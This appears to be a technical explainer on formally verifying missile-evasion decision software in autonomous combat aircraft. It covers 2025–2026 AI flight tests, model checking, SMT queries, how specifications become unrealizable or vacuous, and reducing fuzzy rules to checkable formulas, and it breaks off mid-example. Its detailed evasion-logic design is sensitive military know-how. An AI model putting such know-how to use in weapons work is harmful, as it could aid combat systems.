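# Formal verification of evasion decisions in autonomous combat aircraft by model checking

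## Evasion decisions in combat aircraft and what a model checker does

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software meets a stated requirement. In an autonomous combat aircraft, one natural place to apply it is the software that decides when and how to evade a missile, since that software has to act within seconds and may have no pilot to overrule it. The requirement might be that the aircraft never turns into one missile while avoiding another. An engineer writes the requirement in logic as a specification and describes the software as a mathematical model. A model checker is a program that searches all behaviours of the model and returns either a proof that the specification holds or a counterexample, meaning a concrete input or sequence of events that leads the model to violate the specification.

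Few published proofs concern combat aircraft. Most of the relevant work comes from civil collision avoidance and from studies of uncrewed aircraft. Those problems have much the same form as missile evasion, since something approaches and the software picks a manoeuvre. A major difference is that a missile, unlike an airliner on a crossing course, steers to hit the aircraft.

### What the decision component does

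The decision component is the part of the aircraft's software that chooses a manoeuvre based on estimates of the situation. Other software produces these estimates by combining sensor readings to work out where objects are and how fast they are moving. The flight controls then carry out the chosen manoeuvre.

*Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile* (Niu, Zhou and Xiong, 2025) describes a typical recent example, tested on a simulated F-16. The strategy's inputs are the aircraft's own velocity and attitude (pitch, roll and heading) and the missile's position and velocity relative to the aircraft. The study assumes that the aircraft can observe or estimate the missile's motion, but on a real aircraft the inputs come from imperfect sensors. In August 2026, Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) announced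 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target over eight flights, in which the AI used targeting information from an operational sensor. A proof about a decision component normally takes such sensor estimates as given.

The output can be a named manoeuvre from a short list, such as a hard left turn or a dive, or a set of numbers, such as a bank angle. Pilots under attack also release chaff and flares and jam the missile's radar, as The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) explains. Niu and colleagues treat the manoeuvre as the last line of defence against a missile that resists jamming and is detected late.

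An aircraft can evade a missile that is faster and turns much harder because the missile's turns are still limited, to at most 40 to 50 g in these simulations. When the missile is close, a violent turn by the aircraft can require a sharper correction than the missile can make. The same turn achieves little at long range, where the aircraft does better to run and let the missile use up its flight time. Niu and colleagues therefore trained three policies by reinforcement learning (trial and error in simulation). One turns the aircraft away from the missile, another keeps it running once the missile is behind, and the third makes the hard turns at short range. A fixed rule selects among them based on distance and direction. The simulated F-16 escaped in 80.89% of encounters with missiles flying at 800 to 1,400 metres per second and detected 5 to 15 kilometres away.

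Designers build decision components in several ways, and the choice largely determines how hard the components are to check. A rule-based component consists of explicit conditions, such as "if the missile is within 5 kilometres and behind to the left, turn hard left". Engineers can trace every command to a written rule, but commands can change abruptly at the thresholds, so missiles at 4.99 and 5.01 kilometres can get quite different responses.

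A fuzzy inference system softens those edges by using graded terms in its if-then rules, so a missile at 5 kilometres might count as "near" to degree 0.6 and "far" to degree 0.4. Several rules then apply at once, and the system combines their results into one number, weighting each result by how strongly its rule applies. ALPHA, a program that fought simulated air battles, uses this kind of system. The rules remain readable, but the command they produce together for a given input may be one that no designer ever examined.

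A neural network passes its inputs through layers of multiplications and simple non-linear functions whose coefficients come from training, so it has no explicit rules to read. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, makes the main distinction between symbolic software, built from explicit statements and rules, and sub-symbolic software such as neural networks, and judges symbolic software easier to inspect and verify. Real designs often combine the two. In the strategy of Niu and colleagues, the switching rule is symbolic and could be given to a model checker almost unchanged, while the three policies need verification methods for neural networks.

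### Test flights in 2025 and 2026

AI has already flown a real fighter in evasions of simulated missiles. In a project named Have Remy, students of the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division, to train AI agents (programs that fly the aircraft) and test them on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 used as a flying testbed. After a warning of a surface-to-air missile, the aircraft evaded without any action by the pilot, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026).

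The fullest account is in Aerospace America, the magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and tested them in simplified, randomised missile scenarios. The best agents advanced through increasingly realistic simulations. In the last of these, students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they would later experience in the air. At least five agents reached the final phase, which consisted of about half a dozen flights in autumn 2025. The crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. They took control back when the agent had dodged the missile, been hit, or exceeded safety limits.

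Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports billions of simulated missions in training and over 100 test points in the air. It also mentions monitoring algorithms that measure how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. So the assurance rested on staged simulation, comparison with flight data, and a crew who could disengage the AI. None of these accounts gives a success rate or mentions a formal proof. Participants told Aerospace America that avoiding every missile was not the aim, since in some scenarios escape was impossible.

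The same holds for the next step, AI control of an ordinary F-16. On 16 July 2026 DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from VENOM, a programme that converts standard fighters into autonomy testbeds. Engineers added the AI without changing the jet's core software, and a pilot on board can use a switch to return the jet to human control. The safety case in the announcement consists of that switch and the pilot's supervision of the flight. Brigadier General James Valpiani, then the programme manager, conceded that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI".

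Collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* describes an October 2026 test in which an F-22 pilot sent broad directives to one of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A, and its onboard software worked out the manoeuvres. The first formation flight followed on 26 October, as Stassis (2026) reported in November in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. The aircraft ran Shield AI's Hivemind software and practised tactics against air targets beyond visual range. Shield AI did not disclose how many aircraft flew or which type they were, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. On 2 December, Singsit (2026) reported in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* that another of these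 jets, the YFQ-42, had launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile in an Air Force test.

The published descriptions of these flights do not mention missile evasion, which The Aviationist expects of later generations. The YFQ-44A's live-fire test came at the end of what the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* calls a "deliberate, phased test progression". Flights with inert weapons came first, followed by checks in a simulated environment that the aircraft executed operators' commands precisely. The short public notices do not mention a formal proof, but this is only weak evidence that nobody attempted one, because a contractor may well keep such work confidential.

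Formal guarantees have been used on the X-62A in a narrower role. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes flights with a safety filter, a form of run-time assurance, that held a human pilot within limits on g, altitude and location even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The filter has mathematical backing, but it covers the flight envelope and does not address which way to turn from a missile.

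### Why simulation cannot cover every input

Billions of simulated missions are far too few to verify a claim about every input. Suppose a decision component has ten inputs, and an engineer divides each into only 100 values. That gives 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combinations. Ten billion runs would cover one combination in ten billion, and a computer that ran a billion simulations per second would need more than 3,000 years to try them all.

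An evasion decision can depend on more than ten inputs. In the study by Niu and colleagues, the velocities, attitude and relative position come to twelve numbers for a single missile, and a second missile would add six more. With the same coarse division, eighteen inputs give 10³⁶ combinations. The grid also misses the values between its points, where a narrow fault can go undetected.

Random sampling supports only a statistical claim. If three billion randomly drawn runs produce no failure, the failure rate is below about one in a billion, with 95% confidence. Across 10²⁰ combinations, a rate of one in a billion still allows a hundred billion failing combinations. In civil aviation that might be tolerable if those combinations are also rare in traffic. But an enemy who learns of one has good reason to bring it about, and the failure rate in random sampling is then a poor measure of the risk.

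Simulation is still useful for finding faults. Luckcuck cites a study of a field robot in which a low-fidelity simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs found in field tests. The only mistake is to conclude that no faults remain because simulation has found no more.

### States, transitions and exhaustive search

Model checking completely searches a mathematical description made up of states and transitions. A state is a full snapshot of everything the model represents, and a transition is a permitted step from one state to the next.

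A toy decision component shows how this works. It has three modes: patrol, turn (the evasive manoeuvre) and recover (regaining speed after the turn). A missile warning is either on or off, and it may change at any step. Three rules fix the next mode:

- On patrol, the aircraft switches to turn if the warning is on, and otherwise stays on patrol.
- In a turn, it keeps turning while the warning is on, and switches to recover when the warning is off.
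- In recovery, it goes back to patrol at the next step.

Three modes and two warning values make six states. Each state has two possible successors, because the rules fix the next mode but the next warning can take either value.

The specification is written in temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. "Always p" means p holds in every state along every path the model can follow. "Eventually p" means every path reaches a state where p holds. A reasonable requirement for the toy component is "always, if the warning is on, the mode at the next step is turn."

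The model checker begins at the starting state, patrol with no warning, and lists its successors, then their successors, and so on. It records each state it visits and stops when it finds no new ones. Along the way it finds a violation, and the sequence of states leading to it is the counterexample. The warning comes on during patrol and the aircraft starts to turn; the warning goes off and the aircraft begins to recover; a second missile then triggers the warning again, and the aircraft goes back to patrol. The fault is in the third rule, which ignores warnings during recovery. Test runs with one continuous warning would never have exposed it.

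The model also violates a weaker requirement, that whenever the warning is on, the aircraft eventually turns. If the second warning lasts for a single step and then disappears, the aircraft returns to patrol and can stay there forever. A counterexample to this requirement must be an endless path, which the checker presents as a finite sequence that ends in a loop.

The repair lets a warning during recovery lead straight to a turn. The checker then visits all six states again and finds no violation of either requirement. Because no other states are reachable, the completed search proves that both requirements hold for warning sequences of any length, including those no tester would think of.

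Six states are easy to check, but each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number, so 30 such variables give over a billion states and 60 give over a billion billion. Researchers call this state explosion, and it is the main practical limit on the method. Several techniques make larger models feasible to check. Symbolic model checking represents large sets of states as formulas instead of listing them. Bounded model checking looks only for violations within a fixed number of steps, which finds faults quickly but by itself proves nothing about longer sequences. Abstraction removes detail from the model. If the simplified model still contains every behaviour of the original, a proof about it also holds for the original, although some of its counterexamples may be behaviours the original could never produce.

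### SMT solvers and the search for one bad input

Distances and speeds are real numbers, and there are infinitely many values between any two, so no list can include every state. Engineers therefore use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether any values, including real numbers, can make a logical formula true.

To prove that a component always obeys a rule, the engineer writes a formula that describes a violation, and the solver searches for values that satisfy it. Any values it finds are a counterexample. If it establishes that no such values exist, it has proved that no input breaks the rule.

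Take a component that commands a bank angle *b*, in degrees, from the missile's distance *d* in kilometres and its speed *v* in metres per second, by the formula *b* = 40 − 2*d* + 0.05*v*. The distance lies between 5 and 15, the speed between 800 and 1,400, and the rule is that the bank angle must never exceed 90 degrees. The query combines all of this with the opposite of the rule:

5 ≤ *d* ≤ 15, 800 ≤ *v* ≤ 1400, *b* = 40 − 2*d* + 0.05*v*, *b* > 90.

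The solver finds that the formula is satisfiable and returns values such as *d* = 5 and *v* = 1400, which give a bank of 100 degrees. Suppose the designer then lowers the coefficient of speed from 0.05 to 0.04. Now the distance term is at most −10 and the speed term at most 56, so *b* cannot exceed 86, and the solver finds that the formula is unsatisfiable. It uses the same kind of reasoning with inequalities to rule out every real value in the two ranges without trying them one at a time.

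Real decision components are harder to verify because their formulas split into cases, one for each combination of active rules or of active units in a network, and the solver may have to check a great many of them. It can also run out of time, or return "unknown" when the formula contains difficult functions such as sines, and neither result is a proof.

A single query of this kind suits an input-output property, which limits the command for each input without reference to what happens next. A path property concerns sequences of states. To check one, the engineer can join several copies of the model's step into one formula and have the solver look for a violating sequence. Many model checkers use solvers this way internally, so the two kinds of tool overlap.

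### Verification, validation and neighbouring methods

All of this is verification, which checks whether a product meets its specification. Validation checks whether the specification describes the right product. Luckcuck quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm's informal versions of the two questions, "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?"

On one Have Remy flight, a crew member told Aerospace America, an agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose over, and the negative g left the crew half floating out of their seats. Such a manoeuvre could satisfy a specification that required only that the missile miss. Whether the specification should also limit negative g depends on who is on board and what the aircraft can withstand. Pilots and engineers have to decide that, and a model checker will check the agent's decisions against whichever version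 they write.

A model checker examines every case in a model, whereas a flight test tries a few cases on the real aircraft, with its real sensors and in real air. Luckcuck points to the "reality gap" between such models and the world in which the system operates. A flight test can therefore reveal a false assumption about the sensors that even a complete search of the model would miss.

Like model checking, theorem proving works on models and yields proofs, but it derives the result from axioms by logical steps instead of searching through states. It can therefore handle infinite state spaces, such as continuous motion over unlimited time. It usually requires more human labour, and a failed attempt may leave it unclear whether the claim is false or the proof is merely incomplete. Luckcuck describes a case in which Mitsch and colleagues proved that a ground rover keeps clear of fixed and moving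 obstacles. Their theorem prover carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically.

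## Specification: stating in logic that the aircraft must not turn into a second threat

A pilot would understand the order "never manoeuvre into one threat while avoiding another", but a model checker needs something more exact. The order does not specify what counts as a threat, how nearly the aircraft must point at one to be flying "into" it, or whether the rule covers the turn alone or the whole flight that follows. Translating traffic law into logic raises the same difficulty. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes a project on German overtaking rules whose researchers first had to decide what "endangering" a following driver means. For missile evasion, the order can be made precise in at least three reasonable ways, and an aircraft can satisfy one of them while violating another.

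### An input-output version

Suppose the aircraft can choose among eight compass headings, 45 degrees apart: 0 (north), 45, 90 and so on up to 315. For each threat, the decision component receives a distance and a bearing, which is the compass direction from the aircraft to the threat. The simplest version of the rule limits each command by itself:

*For every threat i: if dᵢ ≤ 20 km, then angle(h, bᵢ) ≥ 45°.*

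Here *h* is the commanded heading, and *dᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the distance and bearing of threat *i*. The angle is the smaller of the two between *h* and *bᵢ*, so it never exceeds 180 degrees. This is an input-output property, so an SMT solver can search for a violation without a model of missile flight.

A component that turns the aircraft directly away from the nearest threat, using the closest of the eight headings, always satisfies the rule when there is only one threat. Rounding to one of the eight headings changes the direction by at most 22.5 degrees, which leaves at least 157.5 degrees between the heading and the threat. The component can break the rule when there are two threats. If one is at bearing 0 and 8 km away, and the other is at bearing 180 and 10 km away, the component commands heading 180 and the aircraft flies straight at the second. If the second threat is equally likely to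 be in any direction, it lies within 45 degrees of the commanded heading a quarter of the time.

Human operators make a similar mistake. *Deep Learning Based Situation Awareness for Multiple Missiles Evasion* (Scukins, Klein and colleagues, 2024) notes that operators who face several dangers commonly concentrate on the most serious one and overlook others. *BVR Gym* (Scukins, Klein and colleagues, 2024), a simulator for long-range air combat, guards against this when training software to evade two missiles. The reward depends on the smaller miss distance, so the software gains nothing by escaping one missile and flying into the other.

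A small change repairs the component in the example. For each of the eight headings, the revised component finds the smallest angle to any threat within 20 km, then picks the heading for which that angle is largest. The smallest angle is 0 degrees for headings 0 and 180, 45 degrees for the four diagonal headings, and 90 degrees for headings 90 and 270, so the aircraft turns due east or due west (a fixed convention has to break the tie). If any heading satisfies the rule, the chosen one does too, because its smallest angle is at least as large.

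Designers of real avoidance systems have arrived at the same idea. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes two generations of equipment for airliners. The older one, TCAS, works out the best response to each intruder separately. If the best response is to climb for one intruder and descend for another, heuristic rules resolve the conflict. TCAS's successor, ACAS X, scores every manoeuvre against every intruder and picks the one with the best worst-case score.

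In their work on multiple missiles, Scukins and colleagues do the same for a simulated F-16 with eight evasive manoeuvres, one for each compass direction, but they compare predicted miss distances instead of angles. The two methods can give different results. Under the angle rule, threats at bearings 0 and 180 leave headings 90 and 270 open at any range, but Scukins and colleagues give opposite threats at close range as their example of a situation with no safe way out.

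### When no heading is left

Each threat rules out the headings less than 45 degrees from its bearing. These lie in an arc 90 degrees wide, excluding its end points. Because the headings are 45 degrees apart, the arc contains at most two of them. Two threats therefore rule out at most four of the eight headings, and three threats rule out at most six, leaving at least two. So with up to three threats, the repaired component satisfies the rule on every input.

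Four threats can rule out all eight headings. If they are at bearings of 22.5, 112.5, 202.5 and 292.5 degrees, the first rules out headings 0 and 45, the second 90 and 135, the third 180 and 225, and the fourth 270 and 315. The same happens whenever one threat is between 0 and 45 degrees, another between 90 and 135, and so on around the circle. Four threats from random directions leave no permitted heading about 1.2% of the time, but an enemy has no reason to choose directions at random.

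A specification is unrealizable if no system can guarantee it under every possible behavior of the environment. Abadi, Lamport and Wolper, in *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*, trace the problem to specifications that constrain the environment, which the designer does not control. With four threats, the heading rule in effect requires the enemy not to surround the aircraft.

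A specification can be unrealizable without being contradictory. Many commands satisfy the heading rule on most inputs, and the rule fails only because the environment chooses the input. Abadi and colleagues treat a specification as a game between the system and its environment, and prove that it is realizable exactly when the system has a winning strategy. To win the game for the heading rule, the system must have a permitted heading for every arrangement of threats. Ordinary model checking searches only over inputs because the software already exists. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) explains that checking realizability also requires considering every possible response.

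The trouble in the example comes partly from the short list of headings. If the aircraft could choose any heading, it could take 67.5 degrees, which is exactly 45 degrees from the threats on either side. With that freedom, four threats can never block every heading. The arcs they block add up to 360 degrees, but the end points of each arc are permitted, so the arcs would have to overlap to close the circle. Five threats spaced 72 degrees apart do block every heading, because each heading is then within 36 degrees of a threat. Allowing more manoeuvres therefore removes some of the impossible cases but not all of them.

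Civil systems also face such cases. In a simplified version of the ACAS X logic presented by Katz and colleagues, the best choice just before some collisions is to issue no advisory, because neither a climb nor a descent would help. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used a search algorithm to look for near-collisions among three simulated aircraft equipped with ACAS X. In some of the near-collisions it found, all three aircraft were told to follow the same climb rate. The study could not determine whether there had been any satisfactory way to avoid the conflict, so it is hard to tell whether the software was at fault.

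### A conditional version

A designer could restrict the rule to three threats, but the aircraft would then have no protection against four, even when an escape exists. A better repair makes the rule binding only when some heading avoids every threat:

*If some heading k among the eight has angle(k, bᵢ) ≥ 45° for every threat i within 20 km, then the commanded heading h must have it too.*

The repaired component satisfies this version for any number of threats, but the component that turns away from the nearest threat still violates it with only two.

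Research on driverless cars took the same step. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. A car surrounded by others cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, so one of the rules is conditional: "If you can avoid an accident without causing another one, you must do it." The rules also rely on other drivers to take care, and Sogokon and colleagues report the criticism that they do more to keep the car from causing accidents than to keep it out of them. An aircraft cannot rely on a missile to take care, but the conditional rule can still be applied to it.

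Almagor and Kupferman, in *Good-Enough Synthesis*, generalize the idea to behaviour over time. They call a sequence of inputs hopeful if some sequence of outputs would satisfy the specification, and they require the system to satisfy it only on hopeful inputs. They prove that deciding whether such a system exists is no harder, in the worst case, than deciding ordinary realizability. A drawback they note is that meeting the relaxed requirement does not show whether the system met the original specification on a given run. One of their remedies is a monitor that reports when success has become certain or impossible.

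The conditional rule also permits any behavior in a hopeless case, so a component that flew directly at the nearest of four missiles would pass. Almagor and Kupferman deal with this by grading success, so that the system must do as well as each input allows. With eight headings, the commanded heading's smallest angle would have to be at least as large as that of any other heading. But this restates how the repaired component works, and proving that an algorithm matches its own description has little value. Grading by something the algorithm does not compute, such as the miss distance, would be more informative.

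### A path version, and where the three disagree

The path version limits what happens over the whole flight:

*Always, for every threat i: the distance to threat i is at least 1 km.*

Sogokon and colleagues give collision avoidance in this form, as a minimum distance at all future times. To check it, an engineer has to add a model of how the aircraft and the threats move. Suppose the aircraft flies at 300 metres per second and holds its commanded heading, and each missile flies at 900 metres per second directly to the point where it will meet the aircraft. The three versions then give these results:

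| Threats | Commanded heading | Input-output version | Conditional version | Path version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles at bearings 0 (8 km) and 180 (10 km) | 180 | violated | violated | violated |
| The same two missiles | 90 | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| Four hovering drones at bearings 22.5, 112.5, 202.5 and 292.5, each 19 km away | 0 | violated | satisfied | satisfied |

Heading 90 points the aircraft as far away from both missiles as possible, but the northern missile still hits it after about nine seconds. Against the four drones, no command can satisfy the input-output version, so the conditional version places no restriction on the command. The drones do not move, and the aircraft passes the closest one at just over 7 km.

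An aircraft can satisfy the input-output rule with every command and still follow a path that brings it close to a threat, even a stationary one. Suppose a drone hovers 19 km away and the aircraft flies 45 degrees to one side of it. The angle between the aircraft's heading and the drone grows until, at the closest point, the drone is directly off the wing. The rule then allows a 45-degree turn towards the drone. Each repetition cuts the distance by 29%, so the aircraft comes within 1 km on the ninth leg.

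The path version comes closest to the purpose of the English order. As written, it is unrealizable because an enemy may fire from too close for any escape, so it needs its own condition. The condition "if some manoeuvre would have avoided every threat" compares the actual flight with flights that did not happen. Linear temporal logic, a common choice for path properties, describes one path at a time and cannot state that another was available. Other logics add the phrase "along at least one path", and Almagor and Kupferman extend linear temporal logic with "there exist outputs such that". Any such condition also depends on the environment model, because an escape that exists against a missile limited to 40 g may not exist against one with a higher limit.

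### Rules that hold because nothing triggers them

A rule of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Logicians call this vacuous truth, and it can make a successful proof worthless. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) describes vacuity in general as a major practical problem, because the model checker reports success even though the system may not do what its designers intended.

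Suppose the model gives distances in metres, but the input-output rule compares them with 20, meant as kilometres. A missile 8 km away then enters as 8,000. If the model keeps all threats at least 1 km away, none ever counts as within range, and the solver proves the rule for any component, even one that turns towards the nearest missile. The formula itself contains no error. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) makes this point about rules that require a response to each request, which hold trivially on a system where no request ever arrives. An engineer therefore has to check the specification and the model together for vacuity.

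A standard test is to replace the rule's conclusion with "false" and run the proof again. The heading rule then becomes the claim that no threat is ever within range. In a sound model this claim fails, and the counterexample shows a threat in range. If the solver proves the claim, the original rule held only because the model never puts a threat within range.

Conditional rules make vacuity harder to notice. Suppose the model measures angles in radians, so no angle exceeds 3.15, but the rule still requires 45. The input-output version fails on the first threat within range, and the engineer can trace the counterexample to the mistake. The conditional version passes because no heading qualifies when a threat is in range. The engineer can guard against this by requiring the solver to find at least one input with a threat in range and a permitted heading.

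### Thresholds and other duties

The 45 degrees and the 20 km are design choices. If the designer lowers the angle to 22.5 degrees, each threat rules out at most one heading, so even seven threats leave one open. But the aircraft may then fly within 22.5 degrees of a missile's direction.

Sensor errors, however, make the requirement harder to meet. If bearings can be wrong by 10 degrees, the component must keep 55 degrees from the estimated bearing to be sure of 45 from the true one. A threat on one of the eight headings then rules out that heading and both its neighbours. Threats at 0, 135 and 270 degrees rule out all eight, so a permitted heading is no longer guaranteed against three threats. Errors can also change which manoeuvre is best. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026) reports that, in simulations, steering directly away from the intruder's estimated position at closest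 approach did substantially worse than steering away from an estimated plane of danger, and attributes the result to errors in those estimates.

The distance threshold involves a similar trade-off. A missile covers 20 km in 25 seconds at 800 metres per second and in about 14 seconds at 1,400, so a threshold in seconds would treat fast and slow missiles more evenly. TCAS does roughly this, using limits on the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance. Generous limits can cause unnecessary alerts, and Katz and colleagues report that TCAS has produced many nuisance alerts as traffic has grown denser. In evasion, a larger radius applies the rule to more threats and creates more arrangements with no permitted heading.

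The aircraft must also avoid the ground. All the evasive manoeuvres that Scukins and colleagues simulated against multiple missiles descend, because a dive adds speed and increases the drag on the missile. Descending is dangerous at low altitude, and ACAS X penalizes it there. In the eight-heading example, suppose a ridge blocks three headings. Two threats still leave at least one heading clear of both the threats and the ridge, but three threats may leave only headings that lead into the ridge. The conditional rule then requires the aircraft to take one of those headings, but the ground rule forbids it, so the two rules are not realizable together, although each is realizable alone. Changing the condition to "if some heading that clears the ground avoids every threat" resolves the conflict by giving the ground rule priority.

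Sogokon and colleagues describe a more general scheme that ranks requirements by how critical they are, with safety first, reaching the target second and comfort last. Almagor and Kupferman similarly let the designer divide a specification into a strong part, which must hold for every input, and a weak part, which must hold only for hopeful inputs.

When there are dozens of requirements, people miss conflicts between them. FRET, a NASA tool, translates requirements written in a restricted form of English into temporal logic. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020) applied it to software for autonomous aircraft. FRET can also check whether a set of requirements is realizable. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) ran this check on requirements for a robot that helps people dress, and found conflicts between some of them. Several checks timed out, and the tool ignored any probabilities in the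 requirements. The study recommends repeating the check after every correction, because resolving one conflict may create another.

### Why safety alone is not enough

All three versions are what computer science calls safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. A specification that contains only safety properties can allow useless solutions, such as an aircraft that never takes off. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) discusses the same weakness in controllers generated automatically from a specification, some of which satisfy it by ignoring part of their input.

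The repaired component can be useless in a less obvious way. Suppose it steers the aircraft towards its patrol area whenever no threat is in range, and a single drone hovers on the route. The aircraft turns back 20 km from the drone, resumes its course once out of range, and then turns back again. It repeats this until its fuel runs out, always satisfying the heading rule but never reaching the patrol area, so the enemy can close the area with one cheap drone. Scukins and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, remarking that the lowest-risk option is often to ignore the mission entirely. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) addresses a similar problem in driverless cars with a rule that a car should not wait forever for a perfect gap before changing lanes, because excessive caution blocks traffic.

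The obvious addition is "eventually, the aircraft reaches the patrol area". Without a deadline, no finite flight can ever violate this, so engineers usually set one. Sogokon and colleagues call the combination a reach-avoid specification and write it as

(◇[0,T] *Target*) ∧ (□[0,T] *Safe*),

where ◇ means "at some time", □ means "at all times" and *T* is the deadline. Against an opponent this is again unrealizable, since enough threats in the right places can keep the aircraft out for good.

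A weaker liveness rule might require the aircraft to be back on course within a minute whenever no threat has been in range for five minutes. The aircraft that keeps turning back from the drone satisfies this rule vacuously, because it returns to the 20 km limit long before five minutes have passed. To rule out that behaviour, the condition has to refer to the routes open to the aircraft. If some route to the patrol area stays more than 20 km from every threat, the aircraft must arrive before the deadline.

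## Covering all inputs: turning fuzzy rules into formulas a solver can check

An SMT solver can check the heading rule, or any other input-output property, only if it has a formula for the command. Designers write a fuzzy inference system as graded if-then rules, but under a few design conditions these rules reduce to a short formula for each region of the input space. A solver can then check every input in that region.

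### From graded terms to one command

*Fuzzy-Based Control Method for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection with Minimal Fuel Consumption* (2025) divides fuzzy inference into three steps. Fuzzification converts each input number into graded terms, inference applies the rules to those terms, and defuzzification converts the result back into a number.

A component might use the missile's distance and speed to decide how hard the aircraft should turn. A membership function gives the degree, between 0 and 1, to which a term fits an input. As distance decreases from 15 km to 5 km, "near" rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, while "far" falls from 1 to 0. As speed increases from 800 to 1,400 metres per second, "fast" rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, while "slow" falls from 1 to 0. A missile at 8 km and 1,250 metres per second therefore has a degree of 0.7 for "near", 0.3 for "far", 0.75 for "fast"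 and 0.25 for "slow".

Each rule has an output, here a fraction of the hardest turn the aircraft can make. The weight of a rule is the product of its two degrees:

| Rule | Weight | Output | Weight × output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far and slow | 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 | 0.1 | 0.0075 |
| Near and slow | 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 | 0.4 | 0.0700 |
| Far and fast | 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 | 0.3 | 0.0675 |
| Near and fast | 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525 | 0.9 | 0.4725 |

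The last column adds up to 0.6175, so the aircraft turns at about 62% of its maximum.

Experts can set the terms and rules by hand, but according to the spacecraft study, this becomes much harder as the number of inputs grows and does not guarantee the best result. The study instead used a genetic algorithm, which scores many candidate settings, keeps and varies the best ones, and repeats, so nobody chooses each rule's output individually.

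### Why every cell has the same short formula

In *Fuzzy Logic Controller Stability Analysis Using a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Approach*, Arnett, Cook and colleagues list the conditions under which the translation works. Every membership function is a triangle that reaches zero exactly where its neighbours peak. Rule weights are products, as in the table, and the output is a weighted average.

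The first condition means that at most two terms apply to an input at any time. Let *x₁* be the first input's position between two neighbouring peaks, running from 0 at one peak to 1 at the next. The two degrees are then 1 − *x₁* and *x₁*, which add up to 1. The same holds for *x₂*, the position of the second input. Four rules are active, with weights

(1 − *x₁*)(1 − *x₂*), *x₁*(1 − *x₂*), (1 − *x₁*)*x₂* and *x₁x₂*.

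Their sum is [(1 − *x₁*) + *x₁*] × [(1 − *x₂*) + *x₂*], which is 1. A weighted average divides by the sum of the weights, so here the division drops out. If *U₀₀*, *U₁₀*, *U₀₁* and *U₁₁* are the outputs of the four rules in the same order, the command is

*u* = *U₀₀*(1 − *x₁*)(1 − *x₂*) + *U₁₀x₁*(1 − *x₂*) + *U₀₁*(1 − *x₁*)*x₂* + *U₁₁x₁x₂*.

Multiplying out the brackets gives

*u* = *K₀* + *K₁x₁* + *K₂x₂* + *K₁₂x₁x₂*,

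with *K₀* = *U₀₀*, *K₁* = *U₁₀* − *U₀₀*, *K₂* = *U₀₁* − *U₀₀* and *K₁₂* = *U₀₀* − *U₁₀* − *U₀₁* + *U₁₁*.

The peaks divide the plane of inputs into rectangular cells, and each cell has its own four constants. With *n₁* terms for one input and *n₂* for the other, there are (*n₁* − 1)(*n₂* − 1) cells. The command does not jump at the edge between two cells, because only the two rules at the ends of that edge have any weight there, and both cells use those rules.

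Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026) also show, in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, that the output always lies between the smallest and largest rule outputs, because the weights are never negative and add up to 1. An engineer can therefore confirm some limits, such as a maximum command, by reading the list of rules.

### A proof and a counterexample in one cell

The four rules in the table make up a single cell, in which *x₁* measures how near the missile is and *x₂* how fast. The corner outputs 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9 give

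*u* = 0.1 + 0.3*x₁* + 0.2*x₂* + 0.3*x₁x₂*.

Suppose the specification requires at least half the hardest turn whenever the missile is within 7.5 km and flying at 1,100 metres per second or more. In the cell's coordinates, *u* must be at least 0.5 whenever *x₁* ≥ 0.75 and *x₂* ≥ 0.5. The solver searches for one violating input:

0.75 ≤ *x₁* ≤ 1, 0.5 ≤ *x₂* ≤ 1, *u* = 0.1 + 0.3*x₁* + 0.2*x₂* + 0.3*x₁x₂*, *u* < 0.5.

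No such input exists, and here we can prove it by hand. All the coefficients are positive, so *u* is smallest where both inputs are smallest, at *x₁* = 0.75 and *x₂* = 0.5. Its value there is 0.1 + 0.225 + 0.1 + 0.1125 = 0.5375.

Now suppose the genetic algorithm, or a typing error, sets the output for a near and fast missile to 0.2 instead of 0.9. The formula becomes

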